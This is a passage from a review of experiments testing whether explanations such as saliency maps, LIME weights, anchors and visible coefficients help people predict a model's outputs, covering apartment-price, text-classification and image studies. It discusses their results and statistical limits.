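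Both subjects saw the same explanation, but it changed only one subject's answer. This is a problem for the normalised gain, which was the same for the expert and the novice only because the explanation settled the same share of trials for both, however strong their beliefs. If Yang and colleagues are right, strong beliefs make an explanation less effective.

They tested the theory on 89 images, 30 that a neural network had classified correctly and 59 that it had misclassified. Subjects predicted whether the network had chosen the true label or a wrong one. For misclassified images, the wrong option was the network's actual answer. Without saliency maps, subjects predicted the true label 73% of the time, although the network had chosen it for only about a third of the images. The maps increased the share of predictions that matched the network's answer by about 14 percentage points on misclassified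 images and slightly reduced it on correctly classified ones.

To find out what explanations people would have given, the researchers asked other participants to outline the parts of each image that mattered for each label. The theory's predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with how often subjects matched the network on each image. Some of that correlation must come from the prior, which the researchers took from the answers of the group without maps. But the full theory predicted people's answers better than the prior alone, which suggests that people compare explanations roughly as the theory describes. The researchers used the group's average prior for each image, so the study didn't test whether individuals with stronger beliefs respond less to the same map.

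*Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (Yang, Vong and colleagues, 2021) provides further evidence that people expect an AI to agree with them. Subjects who saw no explanations correctly predicted an image classifier's output for 85% of the images it got right but only 33% of those it got wrong. The gap was wider for familiar categories, as we would expect if people were more confident about them. Subjects who always gave the true label would have scored 100% and 0%, so these subjects were either unsure of some labels or expected the classifier to make some mistakes.

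*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025) found the same tendency in a task with no right answers. In the study, 300 people made economic choices and then predicted what the language model GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a user. When they could share 100 tokens with a stranger, participants gave away 27 on average and predicted that GPT-4o would give 32, but it gave 49. Each person's predictions also tended to follow their own choices, about as strongly as in a separate group that predicted other people's choices. The study found no evidence that people with more experience of generative AI predicted it more accurately.

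### What an alien could learn

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) ask in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* what an explanation could teach someone with no prior knowledge of the task. They use "intuitions" to mean knowledge and beliefs about the particular task, excluding general abilities such as telling apart the colours on a chart. They separate three things a person might understand: the right answers, the model's outputs, and where the model goes wrong. Replay tests understanding of the outputs.

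How much people know depends on the task. Chen and colleagues use "emulation" for tasks in which the model imitates human judgement, such as sorting texts by topic, and assume that people know the right answers perfectly in these tasks. In the worked example, this would make *k* equal to 1 and *b* equal to *a*, so a subject who ignored the explanation would match a 90% accurate model 90% of the time. In discovery tasks, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, people don't know the answers perfectly.

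Chen and colleagues prove that an explanation can improve replay in both kinds of task, even if the subject has no intuitions. Researchers calculate the explanation from the model, so it can contain information about what the model does. But it contains no further information about the right answer, so a subject without intuitions can't use it to tell when the model is wrong.

Their example is an alien who doesn't understand human language and watches a model sort texts by topic. If the explanation highlights "basketball", the alien can learn that the model associates this string of characters with the sports category, but not whether that association is correct.

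This result concerns what a perfectly rational subject could learn. The alien needs to find out which category the word counted towards, but in a trial like Nguyen's, which highlights words and hides the output, it would see only that some string had mattered. It would need earlier examples that showed the same string together with the model's output. A human subject can do without these examples because they know what "basketball" means.

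That advantage disappears when people's intuitions about a feature are wrong. Chen and colleagues distinguish intuitions about relevance (which features should matter) from intuitions about mechanism (how a feature should affect the output). They discuss a model that treated the word "Chicago" as a sign that a hotel review was fake. The word seems irrelevant, but crowdworkers had written the fake reviews about hotels in Chicago, and people who invent a stay are less likely to mention a particular street or neighbourhood. A subject who dismissed the highlighted word would predict the model's output wrongly, even though the explanation was accurate.

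Chen and colleagues also removed people's intuitions by hiding the feature names. The 242 participants judged whether a person earned more than $50,000, given the person's age and education, an AI's prediction and an explanation. Those who saw only "feature A" and "feature B" agreed with the AI 71% of the time, compared with 54% for those who saw the real names. Because participants could see the prediction, these rates measure how willing they were to follow the AI, not how well they could predict its output.

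In Yang and colleagues' theory, a saliency map would leave the alien guessing in a replay test, because the alien has no reason to favour either label and no idea how it would explain either one. Under Chen and colleagues' theorem, it could do better. Yang and colleagues model each image separately, so their theory doesn't allow for subjects learning from earlier trials how a highlighted feature affects the model's output. If subjects do learn this, those who know little about a task may need practice with the model before an explanation helps them.

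## What did replay experiments on transparent models find?

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues gave people practice with a transparent model before asking them to replay it. Across four experiments with 3,800 participants, they varied how much of an apartment-price model people could see. Seeing how the model worked made people much better at predicting a simple version, but not a more complicated one. The people who predicted the model best were no better at using it.

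### Predicting apartment prices

The apartments were on the Upper West Side of New York and had sold between 2013 and 2015. The researchers described each one by eight features: bedrooms, bathrooms, square footage, total rooms, days on the market, maintenance fee, and the distances to the subway and to a school. They built two linear regressions. One used only bathrooms and square footage, the two most predictive features, and the other used all eight.

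The two-feature model fits on one line:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

For an apartment with one bathroom and 925 square feet, it predicts $1,015,000, which participants saw rounded to $1.0 million.

The researchers randomly assigned 1,250 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to five groups. Four of the groups formed a two-by-two design. Each saw either the two-feature or the eight-feature model, with or without its coefficients, which are the numbers it multiplies each feature by. Participants who couldn't see the coefficients saw a box labelled "model", with arrows running into it from the features it used. The fifth group had no model. Everyone saw all eight features of every apartment.

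The researchers kept the two models' predictions close, because a difference could have made one model harder to guess for that reason alone. They gave the eight-feature model the same starting value and the same coefficients for bathrooms and square footage as the two-feature model, and fitted only the other six coefficients to the data. They also chose apartments for which the two predictions were the same after rounding, apart from one unusual apartment in the test. All four groups therefore had to guess the same numbers for the ordinary apartments, and only the display differed.

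Participants practised on ten apartments. For each one, they saw the model's prediction, estimated the price themselves, and then learned the actual price. They then moved on to twelve test apartments, ten ordinary and two unusual. For each of these, they guessed what the model would predict (the replay task), saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

The table shows the average replay error on the ten ordinary apartments, together with the results of a repeat experiment in which the researchers divided the prices by ten.

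| Display | Error, New York prices | Error, prices divided by ten |
|---|---|---|
| Two features, coefficients visible | $132,000 | $12,000 |
| Two features, coefficients hidden | $206,000 | $20,000 |
| Eight features, coefficients visible | $261,000 | $26,000 |
| Eight features, coefficients hidden | $239,000 | $22,000 |

People who saw the two-feature model's coefficients predicted the model's output most accurately. Their lead over the other three groups was about twelve times its standard error (*t*(994) = −12.06), so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

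Still, their guesses were off by about 11% of the average price, which was about $1.2 million. Someone who applied the formula correctly to the ten ordinary apartments would have been off by only about $27,000 on average, because of rounding. Many participants must have estimated roughly or made arithmetic mistakes, even with just two coefficients.

### Why eight coefficients didn't help

The groups with hidden coefficients are close to a no-explanation baseline. They had the same practice as the others and knew which features the model used, but not how it weighted them. Compared with this baseline, showing the coefficients reduced the error by $74,000 for the two-feature model and increased it by $22,000 for the eight-feature model. A further test confirmed that this effect depended on the number of coefficients (*F*(1, 994) = 41.48).

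It is less certain that seeing eight coefficients made people worse at replaying the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that this group did worse than the other three groups combined (*t*(994) = 7.96), but those three included the group that did so well with two coefficients. The gap is much smaller in the fairer comparison, with people who had the same eight-feature model but couldn't see inside it. Still, seeing the coefficients didn't help, even though they described the model perfectly.

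This is surprising, because using only the starting value and the coefficients for bathrooms and square footage gives the same rounded answer as the full model on every ordinary apartment. But participants had no way of knowing that the other six coefficients made so little difference.

The researchers suspect information overload, where people shown too much information overlook the parts that matter. A simpler reason is that eight multiplications are more work than two, and participants received $2.50 regardless of how well they did.

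Prior knowledge may also have made the model's predictions harder to guess. The eight-feature model lowered its predicted price for each additional room. This makes statistical sense because the number of rooms overlaps with the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms, but it looks like a mistake to someone who knows that bigger apartments cost more. The researchers mention this as a possible reason for people to distrust the predictions, but it could just as easily have made people guess them wrongly. We can't tell from the experiment which of these reasons mattered most, because it recorded people's answers but not how they arrived at them.

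### Dividing the prices by ten

Most Americans don't know what apartments cost on the Upper West Side, and the researchers worried that this might have affected how people used the model. They repeated the experiment with 750 new participants, dividing the prices and maintenance fees by ten to match typical American prices and adjusting the coefficients to fit.

The results were almost the same as in the original experiment. As a share of the average price, the replay errors for the four displays, in the order of the table, were 10%, 17%, 22% and 18%, compared with 11%, 17%, 22% and 20% originally. Again, people who saw two coefficients did best (*t*(594) = −10.41) and people who saw eight did worst.

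This is good evidence that unfamiliar prices didn't produce the pattern. It doesn't show that prior knowledge was unimportant, because most of what people know about apartments still applies when every price is divided by ten. Larger apartments still cost more, and three bathrooms are still a lot for one bedroom. In the model, an extra bathroom adds as much to the price as 350 square feet of floor space, and anyone who finds that implausible will do so at either price level. The practice apartments may also have taught people roughly what New York prices were, which would have left little unfamiliarity for the repeat to remove.

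### Using the model's predictions

After seeing each prediction, participants gave their own estimate of the price. On the ordinary apartments, those who saw the two coefficients stayed no closer to the model than those who had eight features and no coefficients, though Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had expected them to. The first group's estimates differed from the model's prediction by $155,000 on average, and the second group's by $151,000 (*p* = 0.5). The repeat with lower prices gave the same result.

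People would have done better to follow the model more closely. The two-feature model was off by about $178,000 on these apartments, while participants who saw a model were off by between $232,000 and $248,000, depending on the display. Those without a model were off by $331,000, so having one helped a good deal. The choice of display made little difference, at most $16,000, compared with $129,000 in the replay task.

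Seeing how the model worked also didn't help participants correct its mistakes. The researchers made up the last test apartment, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The three bathrooms alone added $1.05 million to the model's prediction of $1.5 million, which was far too high. People who could see the coefficients could see the reason for this, yet their estimates averaged $1.48 million with the two-feature model and $1.38 million with the eight-feature model. People who couldn't see the coefficients gave lower, more sensible estimates, averaging $1.36 million and $1.25 million. The same thing happened with the lower prices.

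The researchers suggest two reasons. One is information overload again, which might have kept people from noticing the odd layout. The other is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. When participants estimated the price, their guess of the model's prediction was still on the screen. Those who could replay the model well had guessed high, while those who couldn't see the coefficients had guessed lower, apparently because they assumed the model would allow for the odd layout. This fits Yang and colleagues' theory that people start from their own answer when they predict a model's. If participants did anchor on their guesses, good replay may have made their final estimates worse.

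A third experiment dropped the replay task. Its 999 participants estimated the price of all twelve apartments before they were introduced to any model, and then revised each estimate after seeing the model's prediction. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the model:

weight of advice = |revised estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|.

Someone who first says $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and changes their answer to $1.2 million has a weight of advice of 0.5. The average weight ranged from 0.55 to 0.64. The researchers' planned comparison, between a model with two visible coefficients and one with eight hidden coefficients, again showed no significant difference (*p* = 0.2).

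However, the paper's appendix compares everyone who saw coefficients with everyone who didn't, and those who saw them gave the model's advice more weight (*p* = 0.001). The difference is small, but it makes the paper's main conclusion a little less secure. Seeing inside the model may make people slightly more willing to follow it, whether or not they can replay it.

This time, people who saw the coefficients were no worse at correcting the model on the unusual apartments. The researchers thought this might be because everyone had already looked closely at each apartment, and because the screen now showed their own first estimate instead of their guess at the model's prediction.

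They tested the explanation in a fourth experiment, with 800 participants and only the two-feature model. Participants didn't have to guess the model's prediction, and half of them saw a red warning whenever an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the coefficients stayed closer to the model's inflated predictions than people who didn't, as before. With the warning, the two groups didn't differ significantly. Anchoring on a replay guess can't be the whole explanation, since nobody had made one, and the results fit the idea that people were overlooking the layout. But the warning also asked people to take the unusual layout into account, so the difference may have disappeared partly because they followed that instruction.

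In a small trial for the third experiment, participants estimated each apartment's price, saw the model and its prediction, and revised their estimate before moving to the next apartment. Those who saw the two coefficients gave first estimates closer to the model's predictions, which they hadn't yet seen. The researchers suspect that these participants had learned the coefficients from earlier apartments. If so, a subject's prior knowledge can change during a test, as what they learn from one explanation carries over to the next.

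### Rules, trees and tables

The apartment experiments varied the number of features in one kind of model. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) varied several kinds of complexity in decision sets, which are lists of if-then rules. For example, the system might recommend either spices or a mixture of vegetables and grains if an alien is calm, or if it is nodding and the weather is sunny. The researchers made up the aliens so that nobody could have prior knowledge of their tastes. In the replay task, participants read facts about an alien and chose foods that the system would recommend. A parallel version was about medicines.

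The researchers recruited 900 people and kept the 367 who did well enough on practice questions and didn't take too long over an answer. They varied the length of the rules, the number of times each condition appeared, and the number of new concepts, such as a named combination of conditions that other rules referred to. In two other tasks, participants checked whether a recommendation fitted the rules and judged whether changing one fact would change the answer.

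New concepts slowed people down most. Each one added about six seconds to the time people took to answer correctly, whereas an extra line added about one second, and repeating conditions had no clear effect. People were also slower when a concept had its own name and definition than when the rules spelled it out each time, which is the opposite of what the researchers had expected. They suggest that reading one long line may be easier than looking up a definition and then applying it.

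None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed, and they think participants handled harder rules by taking longer. A replay score counts only correct answers, so the easy and hard rules would have scored about the same. The results may not apply to people who struggle with such rules, because the study excluded more than half of its recruits based on their answers to practice questions.

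In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) showed each of 1,000 participants three types of model: a decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions; a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability; and a neural network with just three units in its hidden layer. Participants saw the tree as a diagram and the other two as worksheets that took them through the arithmetic step by step, with blanks to fill in. The features had names like "a" and "b" and came from artificial data, so participants couldn't draw on knowledge of a subject.

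Participants first worked out the model's output, "yes" or "no", for one input, then predicted the output if one number in the input changed slightly. For the prediction, they could still see their earlier calculations but had no new blanks to fill in. The researchers analysed answers from the 930 people who passed a simple addition test and said they had really tried. Guessing would be right half the time on each task.

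| Model | Correct replay | Correct after the change | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

The tree was clearly the easiest to replay. The gap between the logistic regression and the neural network was too small to rule out chance, but people did better with the logistic regression once the input changed. With the neural network, their answers after the change were no better than guessing.

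If everyone who couldn't work out the network's answer guessed, a score of 60% means that only about 20% of participants worked it out, compared with 54% for the tree. Completing the worksheet also didn't require much understanding. A person can multiply and add as instructed and get the right answer without knowing what the network would do with a slightly different input. This would explain why participants did better than chance when replaying the neural network but not when predicting its output after the change.

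Slack and colleagues also counted the operations each model performed to reach its answer. People took longer when there were more operations, and some spent over half an hour on a neural network. People's accuracy clearly fell as the number of operations rose for the trees, but not for the other two models. It's hard to tell how much of the trees' advantage came from the type of model, because the trees were also displayed differently and the neural networks needed more operations than the logistic regressions.

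The display can matter even when the models are similar. In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*, Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011) compared credit-scoring models presented as a table, a tree or a set of rules. They asked people to complete tasks with the model in front of them, and recorded their accuracy and confidence. According to Lage and colleagues' summary, people were most accurate with decision tables and also preferred them. However, credit is a familiar subject, so some participants may have had opinions about who deserves a loan. Participants in Slack and colleagues' study couldn't bring such opinions to the task because the features were unnamed.

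### What random assignment does to prior knowledge

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues didn't measure what their participants knew about housing, but they assigned them to displays at random. Each group should therefore have had about the same mix of people who follow the property market and people who don't. With about 250 people in each group, a large imbalance is unlikely. The researchers make the same argument about workers who lie about their personal details. These workers should be equally common in every group, so they can't account for the differences between groups.

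Random assignment balanced prior knowledge between the groups, so the $74,000 improvement from showing two coefficients is good evidence about the display. But the average errors of $206,000 and $132,000 still depend partly on what people already knew about apartments. Estate agents, or people who had never rented or bought a home, might have had very different errors with the same two displays.

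The improvement can also depend on who takes part. In the worked example in the previous section, an explanation that settled 30% of trials had a gain of 0.04 for the expert and 0.13 for the novice. If half of a study's participants were experts and half were novices, random assignment would correctly give an average gain of about 0.08, but that figure would be wrong for either group alone. A study that recruited only experts would find about half that gain from the same explanation.

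Lage et al. and Slack et al. went further by having each person work with several versions of the rules or several types of model. Each comparison therefore uses the same people, so differences in knowledge between groups can't explain the result. Experience from one trial can still affect the next, so both teams randomised the order so that this wouldn't favour any one version or model type.

All four studies showed people a model, or rules standing in for one, rather than a separate local explanation of a black box. So an unfaithful explanation can't have caused people to predict the eight-feature model's output poorly.

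Testing a displayed model also limits what we can learn about feature attribution. Coefficients apply to every apartment, but the subject has to multiply them by the apartment's features. A local explanation of the 925-square-foot apartment could list the products instead, $350,000 for the bathroom and $925,000 for the floor space. This might have helped the people who struggled with eight coefficients, but only through leakage, since adding these amounts to the starting value gives the prediction. To predict the price of the next apartment, they would have to work out the coefficients from the contributions.

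## What did replay tests of separate local explanations find?

Replay tests of separate local explanations have produced mixed results. Highlighted words and simple rules seemed to help people predict the model's output in two early studies, but most later tests found no clear gain. The main exceptions were tasks where the explanation pointed to something people could easily turn into a rule, such as the background of a picture. Most of these studies appeared between 2018 and 2021, so their results describe the smaller models and explanation methods of those years.

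### Highlighted words

In Nguyen's study, the highlights stayed on the screen while crowdworkers guessed the classifier's output. The comparison group saw random words highlighted, and no group saw the texts without highlights. Workers judged film reviews and also made 7,200 judgements about newsgroup posts that a second classifier had sorted into "Christianity" and "Atheism".

| How the method chose the words | Film reviews | Newsgroup posts |
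|---|---|---|
| At random | 52% | 62% |
| LIME, 500 altered copies of the text | 80% | 74% |
| LIME, 5,000 altered copies | 85% | 76% |
| Deleting each word in turn | 87% | 74% |
| Sensitivity to small changes in each word | 85% | 79% |

Compared with random highlights, the real ones improved the replay score by up to 35 percentage points on reviews and 17 on posts.

These results count against González and colleagues' view that the workers relied only on prior knowledge. A worker who ignored the highlights and labelled every review correctly would have matched the classifier on 62% of the reviews and on none of its mistakes. But when workers saw the ten words that the deletion method ranked highest, they matched the classifier on 81% of its mistakes. When they saw ten random words, they answered "positive" for 65% of the favourable reviews and 54% of the unfavourable ones, which suggests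 that they hardly read the reviews.

The workers did need to know what the highlighted words meant, though. Nguyen highlighted only words that supported the output, so a word like "terrific" nearly reveals the output, and some of the gain is probably leakage. The highlights also misled people when the classifier's associations with the words differed from their own. The classifier had learned to associate the names "quentin" and "clint" with praise. These names were among the highlighted words in an unfavourable review that it labelled positive, and most workers guessed wrong.

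Nguyen also compared the share of workers who guessed correctly with two automatic measures. One was the share of words that had to be deleted before the classifier changed its label, and the other was the average fall in the classifier's probability as the top ten words were deleted. Nguyen calls the correlations moderate, but many were weak. For film reviews, the correlation with the fall in probability was about 0.15 when the classifier was right, and 0.29 or 0.37 when it was wrong, depending on the type of mistake. Nguyen attributes this difference to people being unable to fall back on intuition when the classifier is wrong, which makes the quality of the highlights matter more. For one group of newsgroup posts the correlation was −0.16, so explanations with better automatic scores were slightly harder for people to use.

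The workers also guessed more accurately when the classifier was more confident, by about 3 percentage points for every 0.1 increase in its probability. They were 13 points more accurate when it correctly recognised a favourable review than when it mistook one for unfavourable. Together with the deletion measure, these two factors accounted for only 18% of the variation between explanations.

The best evidence that the score depended on the quality of the explanation comes from a final test, in which Nguyen replaced some of the ten highlighted words with random ones. Replacing two words lowered the replay score from 86% to 80%, and replacing eight lowered it to 65%.

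### Rules, and the option not to answer

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, introduced an explanation in the form of a rule. An anchor is a set of conditions that almost guarantees the model's output. For the sentence "This movie is not bad", the anchor is that the words "not" and "bad" are both present. Formally, a set of conditions *A* is an anchor for an input *x* if *x* meets the conditions and

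*P*(*f*(*z*) = *f*(*x*) | *z* meets *A*) ≥ *τ*,

where *f* is the model, *z* is a randomly altered copy of *x*, and *τ* is 0.95. LIME weights have no such boundary. A reader who learns from LIME that "not" counted in favour of "not bad" might wrongly expect it to count in favour of "not good".

Twenty-six students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course tried both methods. In the tests on tabular data, one model predicted people's income and the other predicted whether released prisoners would be rearrested. The students browsed ten of a model's outputs and predicted ten new ones. They then saw an explanation, made ten more predictions, and did the same after a second explanation. The researchers asked them to answer only when they were very confident, and otherwise to choose "I don't know".

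| Explanations seen | Income: answered | Income: correct when answered | Rearrest: answered | Rearrest: correct when answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 55% | 64% | 83% |
| One from LIME | 89% | 68% | 55% | 98% |
| One anchor | 43% | 100% | 25% | 98% |
| Two from LIME | 79% | 90% | 63% | 73% |
| Two anchors | 62% | 87% | 45% | 96% |

Students with anchors answered less often, but they were usually right when they did. They were also faster, taking 13 seconds per income prediction after one anchor, compared with 29 seconds after one LIME explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues care most about accuracy on the answered items, because someone who is often confident and wrong doesn't understand the model. That's reasonable, but it isn't the usual replay score. If the students had guessed at random whenever they chose "I don't know", they would have scored about 72% on income and 62% on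 rearrest with one anchor, compared with 66% and 77% with one LIME explanation. With two explanations, LIME would have been ahead on income and anchors on rearrest.

It's also unclear how much the students relied on the anchors. In the paper's simulations, an average anchor for the income data applied to only 8% to 11% of people, but after seeing one anchor, the students answered 43% of the questions, all correctly. Unless the researchers showed them unusually broad rules, many of those answers must have come from the outputs they had browsed or from what they already knew about income.

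### Practice with a model that answers questions

Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018), in *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, studied a neural network that answers questions about pictures (visual question answering). The network had quirks, such as sometimes naming the main colour of the whole picture when asked about the colour of a small object, and often answering "no" when asked whether it was raining, whatever the picture showed.

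In the experiment, 280 crowdworkers each looked at 100 pictures paired with a single question, such as "What room is this?" Some predicted whether the network would answer correctly. Others did a replay task, predicting its exact answer. The first 50 pictures were for practice and the last 50 were for the test. During practice, some workers got immediate feedback on what the network had done.

Workers who received feedback predicted the network's exact answer 51% of the time, compared with 21% for those who didn't. Always giving the network's most common answer to the question would have scored 31%. In the other task, feedback raised accuracy from 63% to 76%.

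None of the three explanations the researchers tried made a significant difference in either task, whether workers saw them only in practice, only in the test, or in both. One was a bar chart of the network's confidence in its top five answers, with the answers themselves hidden. The other two were heatmaps showing which parts of the picture mattered, including one from Grad-CAM, a widely used method for explaining image models.

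So even having the explanation on the screen during the test was not enough. A likely reason is that a heatmap reveals much less about the output than Nguyen's highlights did. The word "hilarious" suggests the label "positive", but a bright patch over an umbrella doesn't show whether the network will output "red" or "white".

The heatmaps may still have contained information that people couldn't extract. The researchers trained small neural networks to predict when the original network would fail. A network that used the question and the Grad-CAM heatmap was right 73% of the time, compared with 65% for a network that used the question and general features of the picture. But these networks learned from about 81,000 examples, and the workers had 50. When the researchers tried the task themselves, they found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that weren't there.

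Familiarity with this kind of model may have helped more than the explanations did. *It Takes Two to Tango* (2017), an earlier version of the study, mentions that a researcher who worked on visual question answering predicted the network's failures with 80% accuracy, without feedback, while another computer-vision researcher reached 60%. This evidence is anecdotal because it compares only two people.

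### Explaining some inputs and testing others

*Evaluating Explainable AI* reports the first replay tests to combine four design choices. Subjects never saw an explanation of the input they were tested on, which prevented leakage. They made one round of predictions without explanations, as a baseline. The classifier was wrong on half of the test inputs, so subjects couldn't do well by guessing the true label. They also had to answer every question, unlike the students who tried anchors.

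The paper also claims that no earlier study had compared examples with explanations to the same examples without them. This seems mistaken, since Chandrasekaran and colleagues had a group that received feedback but no explanations.

The subjects were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Ten of them came back for a second test with different data and a different explanation method. Altogether, the students gave 2,166 responses. One classifier classified the sentiment of sentences from film reviews, with 81% accuracy. The other predicted from a table of personal details whether someone earned more than $50,000, with 83% accuracy.

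In the forward test, subjects studied 16 examples with their true labels and the classifier's outputs, then predicted its outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs from memory. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again. In the counterfactual test, subjects saw an input, its true label, the classifier's output and an altered version of the input, then predicted the output for the altered version. They then repeated the task with an explanation of the original input.

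Each subject used one of five kinds of explanation: LIME, anchors, decision-boundary explanations, prototypes, or a composite of the other four. A decision-boundary explanation listed, step by step, small edits that would change the output. The prototype method showed a similar example that the classifier had learned to use for comparison.

The table gives the explanation gains in percentage points. It groups the same responses by type of data on the left and by type of test on the right.

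| Explanation | Text | Tabular | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline score | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchors | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototypes | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only the two gains in bold were statistically significant: LIME's 11.25 points on tabular data (*p* = .014) and the prototypes' 9.5 points in the counterfactual test (*p* = .032). The prototype method is itself a classifier, so its gain was measured on a different model from the one LIME explained.

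In one example, the classifier labelled the sentence "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. The altered version replaced "sucks" with "bothers" and kept "funny moment". LIME gave "funny" and "moment" positive weights and "sucks" a negative one, so a subject could work out that the label would probably stay positive. Five out of six responses were correct after subjects saw a LIME or prototype explanation, compared with three out of six before.

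The two significant results are less certain than they look. The table has twenty comparisons, so we would expect about one to reach *p* < .05 even if no explanation had any effect. A strict correction for the ten comparisons in each half would raise the two *p*-values to .14 and .32. The other results don't show that explanations were useless. Each combination of data and method had only about four subjects, so the margins of error were around 8 to 13 points, and the study could easily have missed a gain of five points.

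There was also no group that studied the examples twice without explanations, so practice could account for some of the gains. However, three of the five scores in the forward test fell in the second round.

### Above chance without an explanation

The forward baseline in the study was almost 70%. By the formula in the earlier worked example, subjects who answer from belief alone would score only 50% on balanced items if their mistakes were unrelated to the classifier's.

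The extra 20 points must have come from something other than knowing the right answers. Subjects may have learned some of the classifier's patterns from the 16 examples. They may already have known what mistakes classifiers tend to make, or misleading sentences may have led both them and the classifier to the same wrong answers. Nobody made predictions before studying the examples, so we can't tell which of these happened. In the counterfactual test, subjects could also consider how much an edit changed the meaning. They scored 63%, while always answering "no change" would have scored about 50%.

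Balancing therefore removes the advantage of knowing the right answers, but people can still benefit from knowing what words mean or how models behave. It also leaves baseline accuracy low enough for an explanation to help a lot. LIME's normalised gain on tabular data is about 0.38, from a baseline of 70.7%.

### Ratings and usefulness

Subjects also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on whether it showed them why the system "thought what it did". LIME and the composite got the highest average ratings on both kinds of data. On tabular data, LIME averaged 5.4 and the composite 5.1, although LIME improved the replay score by 11 points and the composite barely improved it.

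In the counterfactual test, the researchers found no evidence that subjects were more likely to be right when they had rated the explanation highly. An increase in the rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points for text, and between −2.6 and +5.3 for tabular data. A small relationship is still possible, but ratings would be a poor substitute for a replay test.

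### Fake hotel reviews

*Explain, Edit, and Understand* used the task of telling genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, which people know little about how to do. People get about 60% of these right, while the two models in the study got 88% and 90%. One was a linear model that adds up word weights, and the other was BERT, an early language model.

The 173 participants guessed a model's output for 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews. After each guess, they tried to change the model's label by editing the review without altering what it conveyed about the stay. This editing task resembles the 2017 version of counterfactual simulation. Only during training did participants see highlighted words, which updated as they typed.

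Some participants saw LIME explanations of BERT, and others saw integrated gradients, another method for scoring words. Two more groups saw word weights from a linear model trained to imitate BERT, and one of these groups also saw lists of the 20 words that pointed most strongly to each label.

| Explanation of BERT | Replay score | Test reviews whose label participants changed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 12% |
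| LIME | 56% | 8% |
| Integrated gradients | 57% | 14% |
| Weights from the imitation model | 61% | 21% |
| Weights and word lists | 56% | 32% |

Explanations didn't significantly improve replay, even with the linear model, where people scored 53% without explanations and 55% with the exact weights. The low scores without explanations left plenty of room for improvement, so good guesses from prior knowledge can't have hidden a benefit. Participants also had enough practice, since they saw the model's output for about 225 versions of the reviews on average. People got much better at predicting the question-answering network after only 50 pictures, probably because tendencies such as answering "no" are easy to spot, while the clues to a fake review are spread across many words.

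The word lists did help people change BERT's label. The researchers suggest that participants learned a few associations between words and labels without learning how the model combined them. That would be enough to edit a review but not to predict the output. However, the lists are a global explanation, because they describe the model's general behaviour. Neither of the two local methods significantly helped people edit the test reviews.

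### Saliency maps that sometimes helped

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, got better results with pictures. They recruited 1,150 crowdworkers for three tasks and analysed the answers of about 240 people in each. In each of three rounds, participants studied five pictures with a classifier's outputs and saliency maps, then predicted its output on seven new pictures without maps. Each participant was in only one condition, so practice with one couldn't affect another. One group saw no maps, and another saw maps unrelated to the classifier.

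The scores below are averages over the three rounds.

| Task | No map | Unrelated map | Best of six methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 62% | 59% | 82% |
| Two families of leaves | 75% | 77% | 85% |
| Kit fox or red fox | 60% | 56% | 60% |

Three of the six methods significantly improved the score on huskies and wolves, and three improved it on leaves. Only SmoothGrad helped in both tasks, and no method helped with the foxes. People shown unrelated maps scored about the same as people shown no maps, so the improvements didn't come just from having something extra to look at.

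The researchers chose the tasks with crowdworkers' prior knowledge in mind. They balanced the husky and fox pictures so that the classifier was wrong half the time. They didn't do this for the leaves, because they expected crowdworkers to know little about botany.

The husky classifier relied on the background, as in the LIME paper. Once a map shows this, the rule is easy to put into words and apply to a new picture. For the foxes, a map might highlight the ears of both species without showing whether the classifier uses their shape or their colour. Colin and colleagues measured how similar the highlighted areas of the two classes looked, and found that maps helped less when those areas looked more alike. This is a plausible explanation of the results, but it is based on only three tasks.

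They also tested whether more faithful maps were more useful, measuring faithfulness by how quickly the classifier's score fell when they removed the most important pixels. They found no sign that more faithful maps helped more. If anything, some of the methods that rated highest on faithfulness were among the least useful, so this measure can't replace a replay test.

### What later studies changed

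The six methods in the saliency study differed in appearance as well as faithfulness. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, separated the two by simulating an AI that sorted line graphs into two classes. Because they built the AI, they knew exactly which part of each graph determined its answer. They randomly assigned 200 people to see highlights that overlapped with this part by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. After 20 practice trials with feedback, participants made 20 predictions with the highlights still visible.

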